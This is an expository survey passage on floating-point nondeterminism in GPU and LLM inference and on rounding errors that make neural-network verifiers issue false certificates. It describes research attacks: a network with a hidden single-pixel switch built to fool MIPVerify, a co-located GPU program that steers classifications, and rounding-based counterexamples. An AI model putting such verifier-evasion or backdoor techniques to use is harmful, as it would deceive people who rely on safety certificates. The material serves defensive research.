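GPUs can differ in how they round as well as in summation order. Most matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA GPUs runs on tensor cores, units that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA does not document how tensor cores round internally, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Tests by other researchers show that tensor cores cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and that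 the details differ between generations. Software may also send nominally float32 multiplications to tensor cores in a format called TF32, which first rounds the inputs to about three decimal digits. The usual error bounds rely on the IEEE rule for a single operation, which does not describe such calculations.

Automatic tuning adds to the variation. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search for the fastest kernel configuration for each of nine matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100. All three GPUs got the same configuration for only three shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the result for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast.

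### Differences between runs on one machine

Choosing algorithms by timing can also make outputs vary between runs on a single machine. TensorFlow timed each candidate algorithm only once, so other activity on the machine could change which one it chose. Schlögl and colleagues started an NVIDIA P100 afresh 33 times with the same model and image. Across those runs, the GPU used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. Once they controlled for the choice of algorithm, the GPU outputs were repeatable, which ruled out racing threads as a cause in their experiments.

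Racing threads do affect the output when kernels use atomic additions. Graph neural networks, for example, classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and each layer adds up numbers from an item's neighbours. PyTorch Geometric, a common library for these networks, uses atomic additions for this by default. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* that the order of addition alone can change a classification, with the input and weights held fixed.

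The first experiment used a classifier that computes one weighted sum of 1,000 terms and checks whether it is at least zero. For inputs whose exact sum is zero, adding the terms in 1,000 different orders in float64 gave results between about −3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹. In 1,000 actual runs on an H100, the results stayed within about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ of zero, so repeated runs covered less than a third of the range that other orders could reach. This comparison is more informative than the absolute sizes, which are a poor guide to other networks because they far exceed the worst-case bound of about 10⁻¹³ for inputs of around 1.

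Shanmugavelu and colleagues then moved the inputs away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². In actual runs, the class stopped changing after 700 steps, but some of the orders they tried by hand could still change it up to step 2,400, and none could after that. This fits the rule that rounding changes a class only where the margin is small enough. It also means that a network can pass a thousand identical test runs and still make an error under another order.

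An outsider can influence the order in which atomic additions finish. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a second program on the same GPU that only multiplied matrices, and searched for the matrix size that most often pushed the classifier towards the answer they wanted. The best size produced that answer at least 82.7% of the time for inputs close enough to the decision boundary. In separate measurements, running a background program and partitioning the GPU each changed the order, but limiting the GPU's power had little effect.

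The effect on graph neural networks was small for ordinary inputs. A ten-layer network classified 405 of 500 items correctly, averaged over 100 trained copies. A search for the most harmful order of addition lowered this to 402, and the background program to 403. The losses were sometimes larger when the inputs had also been perturbed. The paper reports a largest fall in accuracy of 4.6%, although the biggest drop in its results table is 19 items out of 500, or 3.8 percentage points. The search follows gradients and may miss the worst order, so the worst possible loss could be larger.

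### Differences between batches

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible token a score at each step. Even on a single server, the same prompt often produces different text under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same text every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time. A language model normally generates text without atomic additions, which add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. There are usually enough separate sums to keep every unit of the GPU busy without them, and when there aren't,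 libraries can combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

The batch size varies with how busy the server is, because the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. Few kernels are batch-invariant, so an input's output can depend on the other inputs in its batch or on how many there are. With a large batch, each processing unit can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some units would be idle, so the library may switch to a kernel that splits each sum among several units. For instance, a kernel that divides a 1,024-by-1,024 result into 128-by-128 tiles produces only 64 tiles, too few to fill a large GPU.

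Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect of batch size with one matrix multiplication. They computed the first row of the product by itself and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669.25. The input entries ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, and the absolute values of the products in each sum add up to about two billion. The difference is less than a millionth of that total, but it is noticeable because the positive and negative products largely cancel, leaving a much smaller sum.

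Attention in a language model combines information from earlier tokens by adding up a contribution from each one. The server may have processed those tokens all at once or in several pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If it handles 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If 80 tokens are already stored and 48 are new, and the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, which changes how the contributions are grouped in the sum. The output can therefore depend on how the server scheduled a request, as well as on the other requests.

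Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. It received 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The completions first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

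This is strong evidence that batching caused all the variation in that setup. Thinking Machines Lab makes the broader claim that batching is the primary reason nearly all language model endpoints are nondeterministic. That is plausible, since every busy server has a changing load, but it is an inference about commercial systems whose internals are not public. A provider that spreads requests over several types of GPU would also have differences between machines.

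Small numerical differences matter because greedy decoding repeats a classification hundreds or thousands of times, and each choice feeds into the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers generated one request at a time with answers generated under load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched in sequence after it. A change of wording often leaves the final answer the same, but in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

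Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect of hardware and batch size by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

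| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 (points) | Accuracy, float16 (points) | Accuracy, float32 (points) | Answer length, bfloat16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

With only 30 problems, each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so the accuracy figures are volatile. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in float32.

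The divergences came from near ties. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Float32 makes such reversals rare by shrinking the rounding errors, but the summation order can still vary. Yuan and colleagues said that thread scheduling changes the order, which Thinking Machines Lab disputes. Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the GPUs and the batch size, so their measurements do not depend on that explanation.

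### What it costs to remove the variation

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each input's terms in the same order regardless of batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one configuration for every batch and never split the sums. Attention over a long text is too slow without splitting, so Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many processing units are free.

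Their matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel. They had put little effort into making the kernels fast.

Serving software adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang in the same month. vLLM, another widely used serving program, also has a deterministic mode, which is still in beta and off by default. It first required NVIDIA's H- or B-series GPUs, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation now also lists older NVIDIA GPUs and hardware from AMD and Intel. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports building batch-invariant kernels for both training and running its model, with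 an overhead it calls negligible. Developers mostly want easier debugging and more stable reinforcement learning, which can collapse when the training program and the text-generating program round differently.

The built-in deterministic modes can be slow. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. The loss was greater when only one user needed repeatable output. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but the rate fell to 415 when one of them required determinism, because all eleven then had to use the slower kernels.

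Several systems from 2026 reduce this slowdown by using a weaker property that most kernels already have, which is that an input's result does not depend on its position in the batch if the batch size stays the same. LLM-42 (Gond et al.) first generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels. It then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same, and keeps the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it takes the recomputed token and continues from there. In the test with eleven requests, it reached 911 tokens per second. When every request required determinism, it regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

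*CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler use of the same property, padding each batch with dummy entries to a standard shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and reports 5.4% to 6.9% more delay than standard vLLM, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the delay. Xin and colleagues instead keep fast kernels that are each batch-invariant and stop the serving program from switching between them as the batch changes. On two models running on four H100s, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. The output stays the same only while the chosen settings do, so retuning the server for different traffic can change it.

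None of these methods gives identical results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues achieved this for the weighted sums of a language model by avoiding tensor cores, using only operations that the IEEE standard fully specifies, and deriving the order of addition from the shape of the matrices alone. On seven test cases, an A100, an L40S and an H100 gave identical bits, while with NVIDIA's own library the results from all three never matched. The method does not cover attention and some other operations. Getting identical results with different numbers of GPUs requires another method. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch (2025)* proposes adding numbers in a tree of pairs that stays the same however many GPUs share the work.

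### One input, many outputs

A practically sound certificate must cover every output that these variations can produce for one input. Running the network once tests only one of them.

Listing every possible result is impractical if the terms can be added in any order. Since a + b and b + a always round to the same number, there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) different ways to add n terms, which is 15 for four terms and more than 34 million for ten. Many of these give the same result, but Thinking Machines Lab still got 102 different answers when it added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders.

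Real systems use only some of the possible summation orders, so a verifier that allows every possible order may reject networks that are safe in practice. A narrower proof has to state which kernels the system can use, but it may still have to cover many combinations. If each of 20 layers could independently use any of three kernels, there would be about 3.5 billion. Fixing one kernel per layer leaves a single output for each input, provided that each kernel is repeatable and batch-invariant. If a kernel isn't batch-invariant, the output can depend on the server's load, which other users can affect.

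A proof that allows for every order of addition can still miss some outputs, because Winograd's method and tensor cores can each produce a result that no order of standard additions would give. A proof for a system that uses either one must model the hardware's arithmetic or include an error allowance large enough to cover it.

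## Rounding errors inside the verifier

A verifier is itself a numerical program, so its own rounding can make its answer wrong even about the theoretical network f. For speed, many verifiers treat their own calculations as exact. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among them. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they matter when a property holds or fails by a similarly tiny amount, or when someone has designed the network to make them large.

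### Solver tolerances

The solvers behind mixed-integer verifiers, such as Gurobi and CPLEX, compute in float64. By default, they accept constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and treat a binary variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. In the ReLU encoding given earlier, the constraint z ≤ H·d should force z to zero when the neuron is off (d = 0). If H is 1,000, a d of 10⁻⁵ counts as off but still lets z reach 0.01. This slack lets the encoded network behave in ways the real one cannot, so it mostly causes false alarms. A verifier can catch these by running the network on the input that the solver reports.

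Errors in the other direction produce false certificates. To rule out a group of on–off combinations, the solver computes a lower bound on the margin within that group. The bound depends on multipliers, one per constraint, which must satisfy their own conditions, but the solver again enforces these only to within a tolerance. If one condition is off by 10⁻⁶ and the matching variable can be as large as a million, the bound can be too high by 1. The solver may then discard a group that contains a real violation, leaving no counterexample to check.

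### A network built to mislead a solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network for which this kind of failure is certain to matter. Their main target was MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that is complete in theory. The network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and computes

A = max(0, x − 0.5),  B = max(0, 1 + σA),  C = max(0, ωB − ω + 1),

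where σ is below −2 and ω is enormous, for example 10¹⁷. The first class scores C and the second scores max(0, 1 − 2C). For x up to 0.5, A is 0, B is 1 and C is 1, so the first class wins. Just above 0.5, B drops slightly below 1, ω magnifies the drop, C becomes 0 and the second class wins.

The value of C depends on the order of addition. If a program adds the 1 before it subtracts ω, float64 rounds the 1 away, C is 0 everywhere and the network seems to give every input the same class. Zombori and colleagues assumed that the deployed network adds the bias last, which gives the correct answer, but a user cannot easily control the order inside a commercial solver. They used MIPVerify to check whether any input in the whole range gets a different class from x = 0.75. Such inputs exist, but MIPVerify found none for any of 500 values of σ combined with 17 values of ω, whether it used Gurobi,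 CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50 layers and ω = 2⁵⁴, the typical weight is only about 2. With all three solvers, MIPVerify gave wrong results for these networks in more than 92% of cases at ω = 2⁵⁴, and in every case at larger values of ω.

They then used the small network as a switch inside an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch changes the predicted digit to the next one. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing never triggers the switch, but a perturbation well within the allowed radius of 0.1 can. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images had a misclassified input within that radius, the same as for the original classifier, when the true figure was 100%.

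Zombori and colleagues also tried four other verifiers, in tests that they call preliminary.

| Verifier | Small network | MNIST classifier with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Wrong | Missed the switch on every image |
| Neurify | Wrong at radii above about 0.85 | Wrongly "safe" on all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Wrong after a small change to the network | Wrongly "safe" on 180 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |
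| RefinePoly | No test | Wrongly "safe" on 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |
| ReluVal | Right | No test |

Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so its failure may be an ordinary software fault. RefinePoly's 33 errors are stronger evidence of a rounding problem. RefinePoly combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly, which is designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic, so the errors probably come from the solver.

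The proposed defence multiplies every weight by a random factor within 10⁻⁹ of 1 before verification. This barely affects an ordinary network. The MNIST classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11% and its verified error of 4.38%. In the switch, however, the two huge weights no longer cancel, and their sum becomes a large positive or a large negative number, each with a probability of about one half. If it is negative, C is always 0 and the switch never works. If it is positive, C is too large to be lost in rounding. When Zombori and colleagues verified a perturbed classifier in which the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the images.

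Either the defence has to be repeated with fresh random factors or the owner has to deploy the perturbed network. The defence also addresses only this construction, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist. They doubt that running the verifier at higher precision than the network would help, because an attacker could then rely on a rounding error that the network makes and the verifier misses.

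### Rounding bounds outward

Bound propagation needs no external solver, but rounding can still put its bounds on the wrong side of the true value. Suppose a verifier computes the lower bound of a margin in float32 as −2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁴ + 0.5. The exact result is −0.5. With round-to-nearest, the first step gives −2²⁴ and the final result is 0.5, so the verifier issues a certificate even though the exact lower bound is negative.

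The standard remedy is outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). The first step then gives −2²⁴ − 2 and the final result is −1.5, a valid but loose lower bound, so the verifier correctly withholds the certificate. Fast matrix libraries normally round to nearest, so a verifier must either use slower routines or use the fast ones and widen each result by a proven error bound. A fixed constant is not enough. Zombori and colleagues found that ReluVal uses one, and they suspect that an attack designed for ReluVal would succeed.

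### Certified radii that are too large

Some methods compute the largest radius they can certify instead of checking a given one. For a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b, that radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary,

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The formula has no safety margin, so if rounding makes the computed radius even slightly too large, inputs of the other class may lie within it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such inputs by moving from x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then trying thousands of neighbouring floating-point numbers, looking for one on the other side.

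The perturbation's length must also be computed, and rounding can make the computed value smaller than the true one. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. The weak test checks that the length computed in floating point is within the certified radius, while the strong test checks that a guaranteed upper bound on the true length is within it.

| Classifier | Success rate, weak test | Success rate, strong test |
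|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits (best of 45) | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | – |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | – |
| Same size, all hidden weights positive, mixed-integer solver | 60.76% | – |

All of these rates should be zero, but the two columns show that much of the weak test's success comes from mismeasuring the perturbation. The network results are also less direct, because Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial input by taking steps of 10⁻⁵ and then used the verifier to try to certify exactly that distance. The input was therefore beyond the boundary only by an amount close to the solver's default tolerances, which may explain many of the false certificates. An error in the fifth decimal place of the radius would not harm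 any user, let alone one in the thirteenth, where one of the MNIST errors appeared.

No fixed safety margin subtracted from the radius works for all models. With inputs of 3.3 × 10⁹ and weights of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, the error in the computed radius grew to around 1,000 as the number of inputs increased. When Jin and colleagues used outward rounding to compute an interval for the radius and took its lower end, their attack on random linear classifiers failed every time in both tests.

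### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the most common class has a probability of at least p, the method certifies that no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The program estimates p from perhaps 100,000 copies, so the certificate can fail with a small chosen probability, often 0.1%.

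*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a one-line classifier for which the guarantee of randomized smoothing fails. The classifier takes a number x and returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255. In real arithmetic it always returns 1. In floating point, noisy copies of a nearly always pass the test, but only 46% of noisy copies of the point 0 do. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, although the point 0 is only 0.82 away and the smoothed classifier assigns it to the other class.

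The proof behind smoothing relies on noisy copies of two nearby inputs being hard to tell apart. After rounding, each noisy pixel value retains traces of the original value. These traces are faint in one pixel but add up over an image. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found another that differs by at most 2/255 in each value. A noisy copy of the first has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. They used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

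Their repair rounds each noisy copy to the grid of pixel values before classification. Each noisy value is then one of a few thousand whole numbers. The program draws that number directly, without adding noise in floating point, by comparing a random 64-bit integer with thresholds computed in advance to high precision. In the one-line example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, the correct value.

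The repair adds almost no time if the program reuses the same noise for every image, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82, but the certificates for different images can then fail together. With fresh noise, the time rises to 31.70 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.65 to 129 seconds on the larger ImageNet images. On ordinary trained networks, the old and new procedures certified almost the same share of images at every radius, so Voráček and Hein have shown an exploitable flaw rather than a widespread error.

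Unlike the other methods, smoothing can use the deployed program, with all its rounding, as the base classifier, because its theorem holds for any classifier, even a random one, whose answers do not depend on earlier inputs. A repaired certificate covers that program as long as the execution environment stays the same and the other inputs in a batch do not affect the answer. The method requires thousands of runs per input, and its guarantee applies to the vote rather than to a single run.

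### Safe bounds and checkable proofs

A verifier that uses a solver does not have to trust the solver's arithmetic. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed in 2004 how to turn an approximate solution of a linear program into a guaranteed bound. Suppose the program minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each variable xᵢ between lᵢ and hᵢ. For any list y of non-negative multipliers, let r = c − Aᵀy. Then

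c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + Σᵢ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢhᵢ).

The inequality holds for every such y, so small errors in the solver's multipliers do not invalidate it. The verifier replaces any negative multipliers with zero and evaluates the right-hand side with outward rounding.

This correction takes little time compared with solving the program, but it requires finite limits on every variable, and wide limits weaken the bound. With weights of 10¹⁷, a neuron's weighted sum can have a range of that size, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in r could lower the bound by 10. The verifier would then return "unknown", which is unhelpful but not false. The verifier must also apply the correction to every group of combinations that the search discards, which is difficult if a commercial solver runs the whole search.

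Proof certificates go further by separating the search from the check. To show that the constraints x ≥ 0.6, y ≥ 0.6 and x + y ≤ 1 conflict, a solver supplies a multiplier of 1 for each. A small program then adds up the constraints in exact fractions, gets 1.2 ≤ 1 and confirms the conflict. For a ReLU network, the certificate contains multipliers for each case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Omri Isac and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou in 2022. The search can then use fast, unreliable arithmetic, because the checker rejects the proof if a mistake makes it invalid. However, the proof grows with the number of cases, which can be exponential in the size of the network.

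### Exact arithmetic

The most thorough remedy is to avoid rounding altogether. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a Lipschitz certifier that computes with fractions of unlimited precision. They also proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier.

Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. In one, caused by rounding, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for weights near 10⁻³⁸ and certified every input at every radius. The other two were programming errors. One made the constants far too small for certain layers, and Tobler and colleagues used it to obtain certificates at a radius of 1.58 for almost all MNIST test images. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of those images.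 Exact arithmetic alone would not have prevented this, so they verified the code too.

The earlier program also estimated each layer's spectral norm by a method that approaches the true value from below, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate overstate the network's robustness. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It relies on the fact that the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its spectral norm. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time, then computes this bound and takes square roots to undo the squaring. For a matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the spectral norm is 4. The bound starts at 5, falls to about 4.28 after one step and is about 4.05 after two.

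On MNIST, the verified certifier covered 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. Each check took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the norms beforehand took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons. The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

Murray avoided most of that time by running the large matrix products in float64, adding a proven bound on their rounding error and using exact fractions for the rest. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms then took 19.5 seconds, and the results agreed with the exact method's to about ten significant digits. Murray proved the method correct with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it has no such proof.

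### What competitions check

Competition rules do little to expose rounding errors in verifiers. At VNN-COMP, tools must supply a counterexample when they report a violation, but they supply no evidence when they report a proof. In 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but a false proof was penalised only if another tool found a counterexample that passed the organisers' exact test.

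The rules for near misses have changed from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results, one that accepts only exact violations and one that allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The organisers added the second because some counterexamples worked on the hardware where they were found but not on the scoring machine. The 2026 rules of Ladner and colleagues, described earlier, are fair to tools that reason correctly about f, but they often don't penalise a certificate that is wrong by less than 10⁻⁴. PyRAT, which rounds outward, came third, behind at least one tool that does not.

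### A correct proof about the wrong network

Even if a verifier avoids every error described here, so that its certificates are all true of f, some may be false of the deployed program. The small network of Zombori and colleagues is an example. An exact verifier can prove that every input between 0.2 and 0.3 gets the first class, because C is 1 there. But if the deployed program adds the 1 before it subtracts ω, C is 0 and all these inputs get the second class. MIPVerify's claim that the network has only one class is false of f but true of this program.

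Tobler and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their certifier, whose specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic. Murray later found inputs for which its certificates are wrong when the network runs in floating point. Greater precision in the verifier cannot remove such cases, because no deployed system runs the real-arithmetic network.

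## Inputs that refute a certificate because execution rounds

To show that a certificate is false, one needs an input x that the verifier certifies for a radius ε and an input x′ within ε of x that the running network classifies differently. If the proof is correct, every margin at x′ is positive in real arithmetic, so rounding must have changed the class. This is unlikely around an ordinary image, because the smallest margin within ε of the image is usually far larger than the rounding error. It becomes likely only if that region comes extremely close to a decision boundary. Jia and Rinard were the first to search for such inputs systematically.

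### Images that a verifier only just certifies

Suppose a network takes a single number x, its margin is x − 0.5, and the radius is 0.1. A complete verifier then certifies every x above 0.6. At x = 0.6000001, the worst input in the region is 0.5000001, where the margin in real arithmetic is only 10⁻⁷. A rounding error larger than 10⁻⁷ in the wrong direction changes the class of that input.

Jia and Rinard prove that almost every network has inputs like this. Let g(x) be the smallest margin of class t over all inputs within ε of x. If the network is continuous, so is g. g is positive at an input that the network robustly assigns to t and negative at an input of another class. Along any path between those two inputs, g takes every value between its values at the endpoints. For any E > 0, some input therefore has g between 0 and E, and a complete verifier certifies that input.

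Their search for such inputs starts from a test image that the verifier certifies and has three steps.

1. **Dim the image.** They multiply every pixel by a factor between 0 and 1. An all-black image has the same class whichever picture it came from, so for most images the certificate must fail somewhere on the way to black. Repeated halving narrows this down to two factors about 10⁻⁷ apart, where the verifier certifies the brighter image but not the darker one. The brighter image becomes x.
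2. **Find the worst image nearby.** They ask the verifier to prove that the margin stays above a threshold, and adjust the threshold until they know the smallest margin to within 10⁻⁷. The counterexample from the last failed proof is an image within ε of x that has almost exactly this margin.
3. **Let rounding do the rest.** They run the real implementation on that image, add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of pixels, and keep each change that lowers the computed margin, without ever leaving the region. The search succeeds if the class changes within 1,000 rounds.

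They measured distance by the largest change to any pixel. This takes one subtraction per pixel and a maximum, so rounding errors do not build up as they do in a Euclidean length. They also checked each pair in both float32 and float64. So there is little doubt that x′ lies within the certified region, whereas this was less certain for some of the attacks on certified radii in the previous section.

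### Results with five implementations

Jia and Rinard trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, using a training method that makes networks more robust. The verifier MIPVerify certified 94.63% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. For each dataset, they picked 32 certified images at random and attacked the network on each image using five different ways the machine-learning library PyTorch can compute a convolution, all on the same computer. The attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

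| How PyTorch computes the convolutions | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR-10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default routine | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN's Winograd routine | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's method, which has larger rounding errors, failed in half of its cases, compared with about a fifth for the other four routines. The networks, verifier and starting images were the same for all five routines, so a certificate can hold for one routine and be false for another on the same machine.

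The overall rate of 82 in 320 is a poor estimate of how common false certificates are, because in many of the unsuccessful searches the solver ran out of time before getting close to the boundary. False certificates are normal close to the boundary, where the search succeeded in all 35 cases with a computed margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of the third step. In 18 of those cases, the implementation already gave the wrong class before any random changes.

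But ordinary images are rarely so close to the limit. Jin and colleagues object that these experiments, which use a fixed radius, certify altered copies of test images, and that the refuting image lies outside the region certified for the original. Their own attack used unaltered test images but chose the radius to fit each one. Neither approach therefore refutes a certificate for an ordinary image at a radius chosen in advance. It is also unclear what an attacker would gain, since the victim would have to rely on a certificate for an image that the attacker had dimmed to within 10⁻⁷ of the limit.

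The experiment does not fully separate errors in the network's execution from errors in the verifier. MIPVerify used the solver Gurobi, whose default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is coarser than the 10⁻⁷ used in the search, so some of the 82 certificates may have been false even in real arithmetic. The differences between the five routines show that execution matters, but not how many of the failures it alone caused.

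### Why a looser verifier resisted

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify had certified.

CROWN's imprecision kept it from issuing certificates that rounding could refute. CROWN replaces each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off with straight-line bounds, so its lower bound on the margin is usually well below the true minimum. If the true minimum is 10⁻⁷, the bound is almost certainly negative, and CROWN issues no certificate.

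This protection disappears if someone designs a network on which CROWN's bounds are exact. Jia and Rinard built one that takes a 13-by-13 image and passes it through a convolution and two layers of 16 neurons to a single neuron u. The score of the first class is the output of u, and the score of the second is always 10⁻⁷. They chose the biases so that every neuron before u is on throughout the region around a given input, and so that the weighted sum of u rises to exactly zero at one corner of the region and is negative elsewhere. In real arithmetic, u therefore outputs 0 throughout the region, and the second class always has the higher score.

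CROWN proved this and issued a certificate. It had nothing to approximate, because every neuron was either always on or always off. To save time, verifiers of this kind merge layers whose neurons are always on into a single matrix, but the deployed network computes and rounds each layer separately. Jia and Rinard started at the corner where u is closest to switching on and made random changes as before, this time for 10,000 rounds. On all five implementations, they found an input for which rounding pushes u above 10⁻⁷ and the first class wins.

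An attacker can easily disguise suspicious-looking scores of 10⁻⁷ by multiplying both scores by 10⁷ and limiting them to between −2 and 2. The second class then has an ordinary-looking score of 1, and the rounding errors in u grow to a similar size. The attacker can also spread the factor of 10⁷ over seven layers that each multiply by 10. Such an attack would matter to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

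### Counterexamples to a certifier that computes exactly

Lipschitz certificates are looser still, because they use one constant for the whole input space. Murray tested whether they are loose enough to absorb rounding errors, targeting the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. This certifier makes no rounding errors itself, so any false certificate must come from the network's execution. Murray ran Tobler and colleagues' three fully connected models, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, in float32 with every operation rounded as the IEEE standard prescribes.

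In the first search, Murray could choose both the inputs and the radius. The search starts from a test image and uses the standard attack DeepFool to find a point just across the decision boundary. It then repeatedly halves the line between the two, looking for a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary where one is certified for a radius equal to the distance between them. Finally, it moves the certified point outward for as long as the certificate holds. Murray stopped after finding 30 pairs for each model and checked every pair again in exact arithmetic.

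The certificates were false, but only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same models ran in float16, the radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, and in float64 from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The radii are roughly proportional to the format's unit roundoff.

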